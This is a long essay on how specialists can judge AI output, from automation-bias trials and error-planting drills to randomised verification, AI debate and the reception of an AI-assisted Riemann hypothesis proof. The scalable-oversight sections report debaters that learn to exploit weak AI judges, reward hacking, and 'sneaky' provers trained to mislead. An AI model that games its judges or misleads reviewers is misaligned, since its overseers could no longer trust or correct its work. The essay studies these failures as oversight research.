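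When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis without an explanation, radiologists followed it 31 per cent of the time, and the step-by-step explanations did not reduce this over-reliance. A specialist should therefore ask an AI for the best case against its answer, because a list of alternatives may not include an argument against that answer.

Citations can mislead even careful readers. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These judgements were not randomly assigned, so harder questions may explain some of the difference.

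### Warnings and confidence ratings

General warnings mostly reduce trust without improving judgement. In Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 members of the public answered logic and estimation questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words the model generated with low confidence, and some got guidance that did not state the answer directly. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally made people reject good advice too. The disclaimer improved their choices only on the logic questions. People who weren't given the answer directly were better at sticking to their own right answers, but they took significantly longer.

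Wrong AI advice can still mislead professionals who have been trained or warned. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions still scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

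An overall accuracy figure cannot show which answers are wrong. Bono told his analysts that 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, and he awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Given that accuracy and scoring, an analyst should overrule a "harmless" verdict only if the email contains evidence almost five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one. Analysts may therefore have acted reasonably in accepting the agent's verdict on some of the threats they missed.

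A rating for each case is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the rating's effect from that of the accuracy figure. The ratings would also fail if all the models shared an error.

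Hiding doubtful advice can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding an AI's least certain predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from wrong advice but made them miss more cases of the condition. Some clinicians may have been reassured when the AI gave no prediction.

### Feedback and planted errors

Feedback on past cases should improve resolution, because a specialist can learn which kinds of answer tend to fail, though there is less evidence for this remedy than for the others. Personal impressions are a poor substitute for feedback. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. A scored record, summarised by the Brier score, would expose a mistake of that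 size.

Reviewers need to see errors to learn from them, and a good AI may make too few. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations deliberately add mistakes to AI advice and see whether people notice. A trial is still needed to show whether such drills keep reviewers alert. Drills also let organisations estimate reviewers' false-pass rate from the share of planted errors they accept.

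Drills can also distort trust. Suppose an AI makes two errors in 100 results and an organiser adds ten wrong results. Reviewers will see 12 errors in 110, or 11 per cent, and may conclude that the AI is more than five times as unreliable as it is. The organiser should tell reviewers how many errors the drill will add, and reveal each added error as soon as they give a verdict on it, so that nobody relies on it. If each review takes four hours, the ten extra results will take 40 hours to review.

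### From ten-minute cases to months of research

Most of these experiments used short tasks with known answers, and they may exaggerate how much specialists over-rely on AI in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, and they found much weaker evidence of over-reliance. People with nothing at stake may not bother to check. A mathematician deciding whether to build on a theorem has more to lose, and can wait, ask colleagues or run a proof checker.

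Other features of long research could make over-reliance worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Changing a diagnosis on a form takes seconds, while finding and explaining the flaw in a long proof can take weeks. An impressive score also hid the flaw in Ma and colleagues' task.

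The percentages from these experiments therefore do not transfer to a result that takes months of work, and nobody can count over-reliance and under-reliance on a theorem that has not yet been settled. The practice of forming a view before seeing the AI's is easier to carry over. A referee may be unable to do this for a whole 150-page proof, but before she opens the AI's review she can write down which lemmas look weakest and what would convince her of each. Her group can then test that habit on individual lemmas with known errors, where it can count both over-reliance and under-reliance.

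## Getting checkable work from an AI stronger than its reviewers

A list of the lemmas that look weakest helps a referee only if she can recognise an error once she looks in the right place. That becomes less likely as AI systems overtake their reviewers, because stronger systems make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to see.

In a hypothetical example, a referee reads proofs from two systems. The older system is right half the time and makes crude mistakes. She accepts 90 per cent of its correct proofs and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, so her approval raises confidence in a proof from 50 to 82 per cent. The newer system is right 90 per cent of the time, but its errors are too subtle for her, and she accepts 90 per cent of its proofs whether they are right or wrong. Her approval therefore leaves confidence unchanged at 90 per cent. Readers can still trust the newer system's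 proofs more, because the system itself is right more often.

Other checks have a false-pass rate that does not depend on the reviewer's skill. Anyone who can multiply can confirm Cole's factors, and Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether or not the person running it understands the theorem. A specialist should look for such a check before she relies on her own reading.

### Freivalds's test

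In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose an AI reports that A times B equals C. The checker does not need to repeat the multiplication. She goes through these steps instead:

1. She makes a list of numbers, r, by tossing a coin for each entry and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails.
2. She multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. To multiply a matrix by a list, she multiplies the entries in each row by the matching numbers in the list and adds them up.
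3. She multiplies C by r.
4. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they match, C passes the round.

A correct C always passes, because A(Br) and (AB)r are equal for every r.

For a small case, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The true product has rows (2, 7) and (6, 15). The AI's version of C has rows (2, 7) and (6, 14), so its last entry is wrong. There are four equally likely lists:

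| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (7, 15) | (7, 14) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (9, 21) | (9, 20) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer can pass more often, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between AB and C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, d. When the checker multiplies the row containing d by r, she gets s + d × t, where t is the coin toss multiplied by d and s depends only on the other tosses. If s is zero, heads gives d, which is not zero. If s is not zero, tails gives s. So however the other coins land, at least one of the two results of this toss exposes the error.

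A wrong C has at most one chance in 1,048,576 of passing all 20 rounds. Passing therefore gives a likelihood ratio of more than a million, enough to raise confidence that C is correct from one in 1,000 to 99.9 per cent. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes a trillion.

The rounds are independent because the checker tosses new coins each time. Repeated reviews by AI models have no such guarantee, since they may all miss the same mistake. The check works only if the AI commits to C before it has access to r. If it could predict that the checker would use (1, 0), it could put all its errors in the second column, where they would not affect the result.

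### Questioning a powerful prover

Interactive proofs extend this idea to a conversation. A checker with little computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power, and uses random choices to catch false answers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, as did László Babai independently.

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of 1,000 points are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The prover has no obvious object to show as evidence that such a relabelling doesn't exist. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a test that doesn't require the checker to know how to compare networks herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, randomly shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network she started with. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover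 can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the prover can only guess. When the test is repeated 20 times with a new toss and shuffle each time, a prover who is guessing has less than one chance in a million of being right every time.

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how to check a sum that is far too long to add up. The method is easiest to see on a short sum, such as the total of the four values of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y when x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that this total is 10.

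1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends a formula for the total in terms of x, which is 4x + 3. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 23, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 5 + 18 = 23.
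4. She picks a random number for y, say 7. The formula gives 96. She works out g(5, 7) herself, gets 96 and accepts the claim.

If the prover had claimed a total of 12, its first formula would have had to add up to 12, so the formula would have been false. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so if the checker picks x at random from a million possible numbers, the false formula has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the true value there. If it gives a different value, the prover has to defend another false total in the next step, and in the last step the checker does the calculation herself.

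With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have 2^100 terms, more than any computer could add. The checker would need only 100 rounds and one calculation of her own. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

### Why most science has no such test

These methods work because the algebra turns one error into many. A prover who claims a false total has to give a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, so a random question will probably expose it. But a wrong sign in one lemma of a research paper leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and a reader who checks pages at random will probably miss it.

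The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that errors spread through the whole proof. A checker who reads a few randomly chosen symbols then has a good chance of detecting one. But someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, and a reader who has such a proof can usually check it with a Lean kernel instead.

Questioning a model can't verify its claims about the physical world, because its answers about, say, a predicted compound are only more predictions. Many other scientific claims have no exact statement to test, such as the claim that one explanation of some data is the best available.

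A specialist can sometimes get a checkable result by asking for more than the answer. Suppose an AI plans production for a factory that earns 3x + 2y thousand dollars from x tons of one product and y tons of another. The factory can make at most 4 tons in total and at most 2 tons of the first product. The AI recommends 2 tons of each, which earns $10,000. Anyone can check that figure, but a manager also wants to know that no other plan earns more.

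The AI can prove this by giving her two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Doubling the first limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the second, x ≤ 2, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, so no plan can earn more than $10,000. The theory of linear programming guarantees that every problem of this type with a best plan has such multipliers, even if it has millions of variables. The manager should therefore ask for them whenever she asks for the plan.

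### Debate before a weaker judge

Researchers in scalable oversight study how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, including when the supervisors have no direct way to check the work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides between them. Researchers hope that an honest debater can show the judge a flaw in the other side's argument that the judge could not have found alone.

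Debate works well on a long calculation. Suppose two debaters agree on the starting values of a million-step calculation but disagree about its result. The judge asks both for the value after step 500,000. If their answers differ, they first disagreed in the first half; otherwise, they first disagreed in the second. After 20 such questions, only one step is left. Both debaters accept its input and dispute its output, so the judge can settle the dispute by working out that step. Arguments in words are harder to divide up, which is why researchers have tested debate with human judges.

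*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported the best-known early success with debate. The debaters could read a story and quote from it to judges who could not see it. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and of AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. However, these judges mainly lacked information, whereas a mathematician who reviews a proof by a stronger AI has the whole text but lacks the ability to judge it. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

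In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people without hiding any text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Other judges took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements.

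| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single AI | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then voted | 43% | 63% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident judges | 46% | 65% |

The debates clearly moved people towards the truth, unlike a single AI adviser. But judges who read a debate on their own were still only 8 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss. The percentages imply that there were about 90 of these judges, too few to rule out chance. Even if that accuracy is real, such a judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, while a single round of Freivalds's test has a ratio of at least 2.

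Judges were also overconfident. Of those who said after a debate that they were at least 85 per cent sure, 75 per cent were right. Accuracy did not improve in the groups that discussed the debate afterwards, going from 63 to 62 per cent.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance. A specialist therefore cannot assume that a cheaper model can do the judging for her.

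The gap in ability between debater and judge seems to matter. Carro and colleagues report that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition should hold when the AI is stronger than every reviewer, but a larger gap also makes supervision harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games, including debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. At a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

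An AI's good record can also make its answers harder to judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from an AI that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Giving them useful help proved difficult. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having the AI argue for the false statement as often as for the true one, but specialists reviewing a strong system don't face such an even split.

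### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained a stronger model by rewarding it for solutions the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when the model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated both steps several times, and the verifier became harder to fool.

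People also benefited, although nobody had trained the models on human judgements. As training went on, reviewers with little time checked the helpful solutions more accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get right answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and reviewers made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

The method has two drawbacks. The model trained for readable solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training can produce a model that misleads its readers more effectively. Moreover, training the verifier required the right answer to every problem. Open research questions have no known answers, so a developer would have to train on settled problems and hope that the model also writes readable solutions to open ones.

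Judges in debate training do not need an answer key when judging. Carro and colleagues describe three results. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when models had trained by debating against themselves. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with standard training, in which an AI scores the answers without a debate. Debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers wanted. Also in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. This improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

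### AI referees and the Masullo draft

If human reviewers are too slow or not skilled enough, another AI can check the work. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of the errors. Only 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched these known errors, though some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

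Today's models are far stronger. OSVerify, for example, found a real mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. But it may have missed other mistakes in those papers, and there is no comparable detection rate for current systems.

An unplanned trial of AI referees began on 20 November 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo proposing a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo at Stanford, had studied it closely for months, and Vakil thought it looked good so far.

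About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The mathematician John Baez summarized the reports, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). He said that one important calculation might be wrong, an inference did not hold, and the part that should have reached the final conclusion contained only placeholders.

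Anyone could have seen some of these problems without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) lists a section on page 514 that consisted of a heading and the footnote "Include section." The chapter that should have derived the hypothesis was two pages long, and one of its theorems had no statement. The draft contained 17 references marked "??". Masullo had planned to spend about another year on the text and said he knew it had many errors.

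The case is therefore weak evidence that AI referees find subtle mistakes. The calculation and the inference are more interesting because a leading expert had read the draft for months. However, he may already have known about them, since he told reporters that the manuscript was undergoing major revision. The speed is more impressive, because a person reading one page an hour would need more than five months of full-time work to read 940 pages.

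Nobody has published how many false alarms the models raised, and a report of an error is weak evidence if the AI often objects to correct proofs too. A specific error that a reviewer can confirm is much more useful, because she doesn't have to rely on the AI's track record. An AI that cannot solve a problem may still produce a checkable counterexample to one lemma.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

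A second AI referee helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Several studies have measured how much models' mistakes overlap using multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong answer.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, which makes strong models less reliable for checking other strong models.

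In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3 per cent of questions right compared with 90.5 per cent.

Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had dissented and was right. A specialist can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to look closer, instead of treating agreement as proof. Some of this effort would be wasted, because models also dissent when the majority is right.

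Agreement between two AI models does not guarantee a correct answer, even when both are confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually had high confidence scores, averaging about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample is small, and a few of the questions may have been faulty.

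These studies do not show how often AI referees miss the same errors in research papers, where a referee can miss an error in many ways and there are no options to choose from. A group that wants to combine AI referees can measure this overlap by planting errors in proofs it understands. If one referee misses 20 of 100 planted errors and the second misses 15 of those 20, the second adds little because it catches only five errors that the first missed, even if it found 80 of the 100 on its own.

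### Can a stronger system persuade a judge of a falsehood?

Training a system to win debates rewards it for convincing the judge, whether or not its answer is true. A capable debater could learn to exploit people's biases. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this judge hacking and show that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic mistakes. Wells's debaters have already learned to exploit an AI judge.

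Defenders of debate reply that a debater who lies faces an opponent of equal ability. Irving and colleagues suggested that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, a single persuasive adviser argues without an opponent, which may explain why it did not help the judges in the 2026 experiment.

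The reply depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw. A dishonest debater might argue for a false conclusion in 100 plausible steps, with neither side able to identify the step that fails. The honest debater could then only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed that one AI break the argument into steps and the other estimate how likely each step is to be true, so that the second AI does not have to find the exact flaw. They prove that this works under certain assumptions, but the proof is about idealised debaters and does not show how real models and judges will behave.

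Carro and colleagues also found signs that falsehoods can have the advantage. They gave AI judges true or false starting beliefs and let them discuss each debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models and assigned personalities, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. Mixed panels may offer some protection, though the experiment cannot separate the effects of the different models and personalities.

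A more dependable defence is to let the debaters choose what to check, but have the judge decide who is right by checking it, not by how well they argue. If they disagree about whether a lemma holds for n = 6, she can have a computer work out that case, and a persuasive debater can't change the result. If they disagree about what a cited theorem assumes, she can open the paper, and if they disagree about a step of a proof, each can try to prove their side in Lean. A persuasive debater can still waste her time on these checks.

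When no test can settle the dispute, a group can at least measure how easily the AI misleads its judges. An organiser picks 50 true lemmas and 50 false ones, without the judges knowing which are which, and has the AI argue as well as it can that all 100 are true. If the judges accept 45 of the true lemmas and 30 of the false ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The organiser should repeat the exercise with each new version of the AI, since a more persuasive version might convince the judges that 40 of the false lemmas are true.

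## Relying on a result that no person understands

Mathematicians can now cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, but nobody can explain from start to finish why it is true. Maier reports that Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, says he has not yet mastered large parts of it. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. Several proof checkers have accepted the Lean code, so the theorem is not in serious doubt. How much the missing explanation matters depends on what people want to do with the theorem.

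### How far people have digested a proof

Three AI-assisted results appeared on 20 November 2026. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how "digested" they were, starting with the most digested:

| Result | What people could read |
|---|---|
| The equations for a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force | A paper that people can follow |
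| The equations for a viscous fluid can do the same | A paper with a clear strategy that still needs a proper write-up |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Only Lean code |

The order reflects how much a reader can learn from each result, not how likely it is to be right, since all three came with a Lean proof. For the viscous fluid, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected that a proof might work this way. According to Gamburd, Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of the pair's earlier work on fluids to Tao in a half-hour phone call. In November, nobody could have explained the main ideas of the Riemann hypothesis proof in a call like that.

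People began trying to understand that proof at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and finds that most of the difficulty lies in a single estimate, which limits how far certain sums over the primes can rise above their expected size. A zero of the zeta function that violated the hypothesis would break that limit. Lean has separately confirmed that the hypothesis follows from the estimate, so a number theorist can study that deduction while taking the estimate for granted. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI tools. It reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

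Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. Reading the 250,000-page draft at a page an hour would take about 125 years of full-time work, so it seems to belong to the second group. But within five days, colleagues of Alpöge's had made the Lean code far shorter. The length of a first version therefore doesn't reliably show whether people will ever understand a proof.

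### What an explanation adds

The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. Thurston thought they left because his papers had given them answers when they wanted a way of thinking, not because the field had run out of good questions. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

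An explanation without a complete proof causes trouble too. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited one of Thurston's own later theorems as a great insight whose incomplete proof could hold other people up. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a real solution must be both logically correct and intelligible, and that OpenAI's September result on fluids was so far only an answer. That standard is reasonable for a prize committee but too strict for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

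Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes Thurston in support of a wider argument. Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, training students and building theories, and progress on one used to bring progress on the others. They could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of everything else. AI can now produce solutions without the rest, so the measure no longer works. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages:

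1. Find a proof.
2. Verify it.
3. Explain it clearly.
4. Have other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. Work it into the standard theory of the subject.

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects backlogs at the later ones. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable, because many applications become possible only after people find the right general form of a result. The Riemann proof passed quickly through the first two stages and has barely entered the third.

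Understanding also makes a proof easier to repair. Klowden and Tao point out that when an argument has a clear strategy, people can often fix a local error without abandoning the approach. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl says that a theorem is often true even when its written proof contains a mistake. A Lean proof is much less likely to contain a mistake, but if someone found one in a proof that nobody understood, nobody could say how much of the argument was still valid.

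Daniel Litt is more cheerful. He imagines a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof, so that a mathematician could never add a new one. Litt told Scientific American that his job "wouldn't even change at all", because the job is to understand things and he would have plenty to understand. His scenario leaves out how people would choose what to read and who would pay them, but it separates finding a proof from understanding one.

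*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) applies the story to Alpöge, comparing the release of the proof to taking a book off the shelf so that everyone could try to read it. The number theorist Brian Conrad had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees because the alternative was to throw the proof away, and thinks Alpöge was not claiming credit in the traditional sense. Persiflage later conceded that the library comparison made Alpöge sound too passive.

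Conrad's objection is stronger against someone who releases a proof and then moves on. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known. Alpöge said plainly what he did not understand, and he plans to write up the proof and give talks about it.

### Should the AI's verdict replace your own reasons?

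While no one can explain a result, a specialist may have to decide how much weight to give her own judgement against that of a system that is usually better. Philosophers have given two main answers.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces a person's own reasons for acting rather than adding to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this account, if a specialist has good grounds to think that an AI is more likely to be right than she is, its verdict should replace her own reasons on that question. The main argument is that someone who follows a better judge except when she disagrees will usually do worse than someone who always follows it, because she will be wrong in most of their disagreements.

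Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something absurd. Lackey would treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else.

Suppose a specialist reads 10,000 proofs by an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time. She thinks she sees an error in 10 per cent of the right proofs and 40 per cent of the wrong ones:

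| | Right proofs | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,800 | 200 |
| She sees an apparent error | 980 | 80 |

When she sees an apparent error, the proof is still right in 980 cases out of 1,060, or 92 per cent. If she rejected every such proof, she would usually be wrong, as Raz's argument implies. But her confidence should fall from 98 to 92 per cent, whereas under the first account it would stay at 98. If her decision requires 95 per cent confidence, she should stop and investigate. A defender of the first account could also reach 92 per cent by using the AI's record only in cases where she objects, but that would count her objection as evidence, as Lackey recommends.

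Raz saw that some mistakes are easier to recognise than others. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong. But an error of thousands may be impossible to spot without redoing the sum. He left open whether an authority's instruction still binds people when it is clearly mistaken.

A specialist should therefore try to turn a vague objection into a clear one. "This step looks wrong" is weak evidence against a strong AI. But if the step implies that every number of some kind is even, and she finds one that is odd, the AI's record hardly matters. She should also work out whether her objection means the theorem might be false or only that the written proof is flawed.

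Lackey's account fits research better, because it gives the specialist a reason to keep investigating. But it requires her to weigh the evidence well, and in experiments doctors often gave AI advice too much or too little weight. For low-stakes decisions that staff make many times a day, an organisation might reasonably tell them to follow the AI and log every apparent error for later review.

### What happened in chess

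Buckmaster called OpenAI's September announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. Chess players have since had decades of practice with computer answers they can't explain. These answers come from two kinds of program, which deserve different amounts of trust.

A chess endgame database gives exact answers. A program lists every possible position with a few given pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards to find which positions lead to them by force. Experts had believed since 1851 that a lone knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain set-up. In 1983 Ken Thompson's database showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take them 66 moves. A few years earlier, the grandmaster Walter Browne had tried to win with a queen against a rook, with the rook's moves coming from a database.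 Players considered this win fairly easy, but he failed to achieve it within 50 moves. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Players accepted these verdicts although the moves often made no sense to them. A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The international federation relaxed this rule for some of these endings in the 1980s, then restored the 50-move limit for all of them in 1992. In one position with seven pieces, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and no person can explain most of them. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn studied databases for smaller endings and wrote books of advice that people could use at the board. Number theorists have now begun the same work of turning results into something people can understand.

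A chess engine's score for a complicated position is an estimate. Engines beat every human player, yet they have sometimes shown a large advantage in a "fortress", a position where the weaker side can't be dislodged. A strong player who recognises a fortress can test her view by letting the engine play on to see whether it makes progress. She also has to play her own games without the engine. A move she doesn't understand may lead to a position she can't handle, so it may be sensible for her to choose a slightly weaker move.

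In the comparison with chess, a Lean proof is more like a database, and an AI's unproved claim is more like an engine's score. The comparison has limits, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. De Toffoli and Duede reject the idea that AI could "solve" mathematics as if it were a game, because mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking.

### What people can build on the Riemann hypothesis

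Thousands of published results assume some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and for many of them it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to work if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, on this assumption, a number n is prime if it passes Miller's test for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. A programmer can now rely on this guarantee without understanding the new proof.

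Other results depend on a version of the hypothesis that was not proved in November. In 1967 Christopher Hooley assumed the hypothesis for a wider family of functions and showed that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 does after six. The Lean theorems do not cover that wider family, so his result still depends on an unproved assumption.

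Someone who wants to extend the proof to that wider family needs the explanation. Alpöge expects the method to extend, but other people can't yet judge whether it will. For now, a specialist can safely use the theorem exactly as it is stated in Lean, but claims about what else the method can do are still guesses.

### Marking what depends on it

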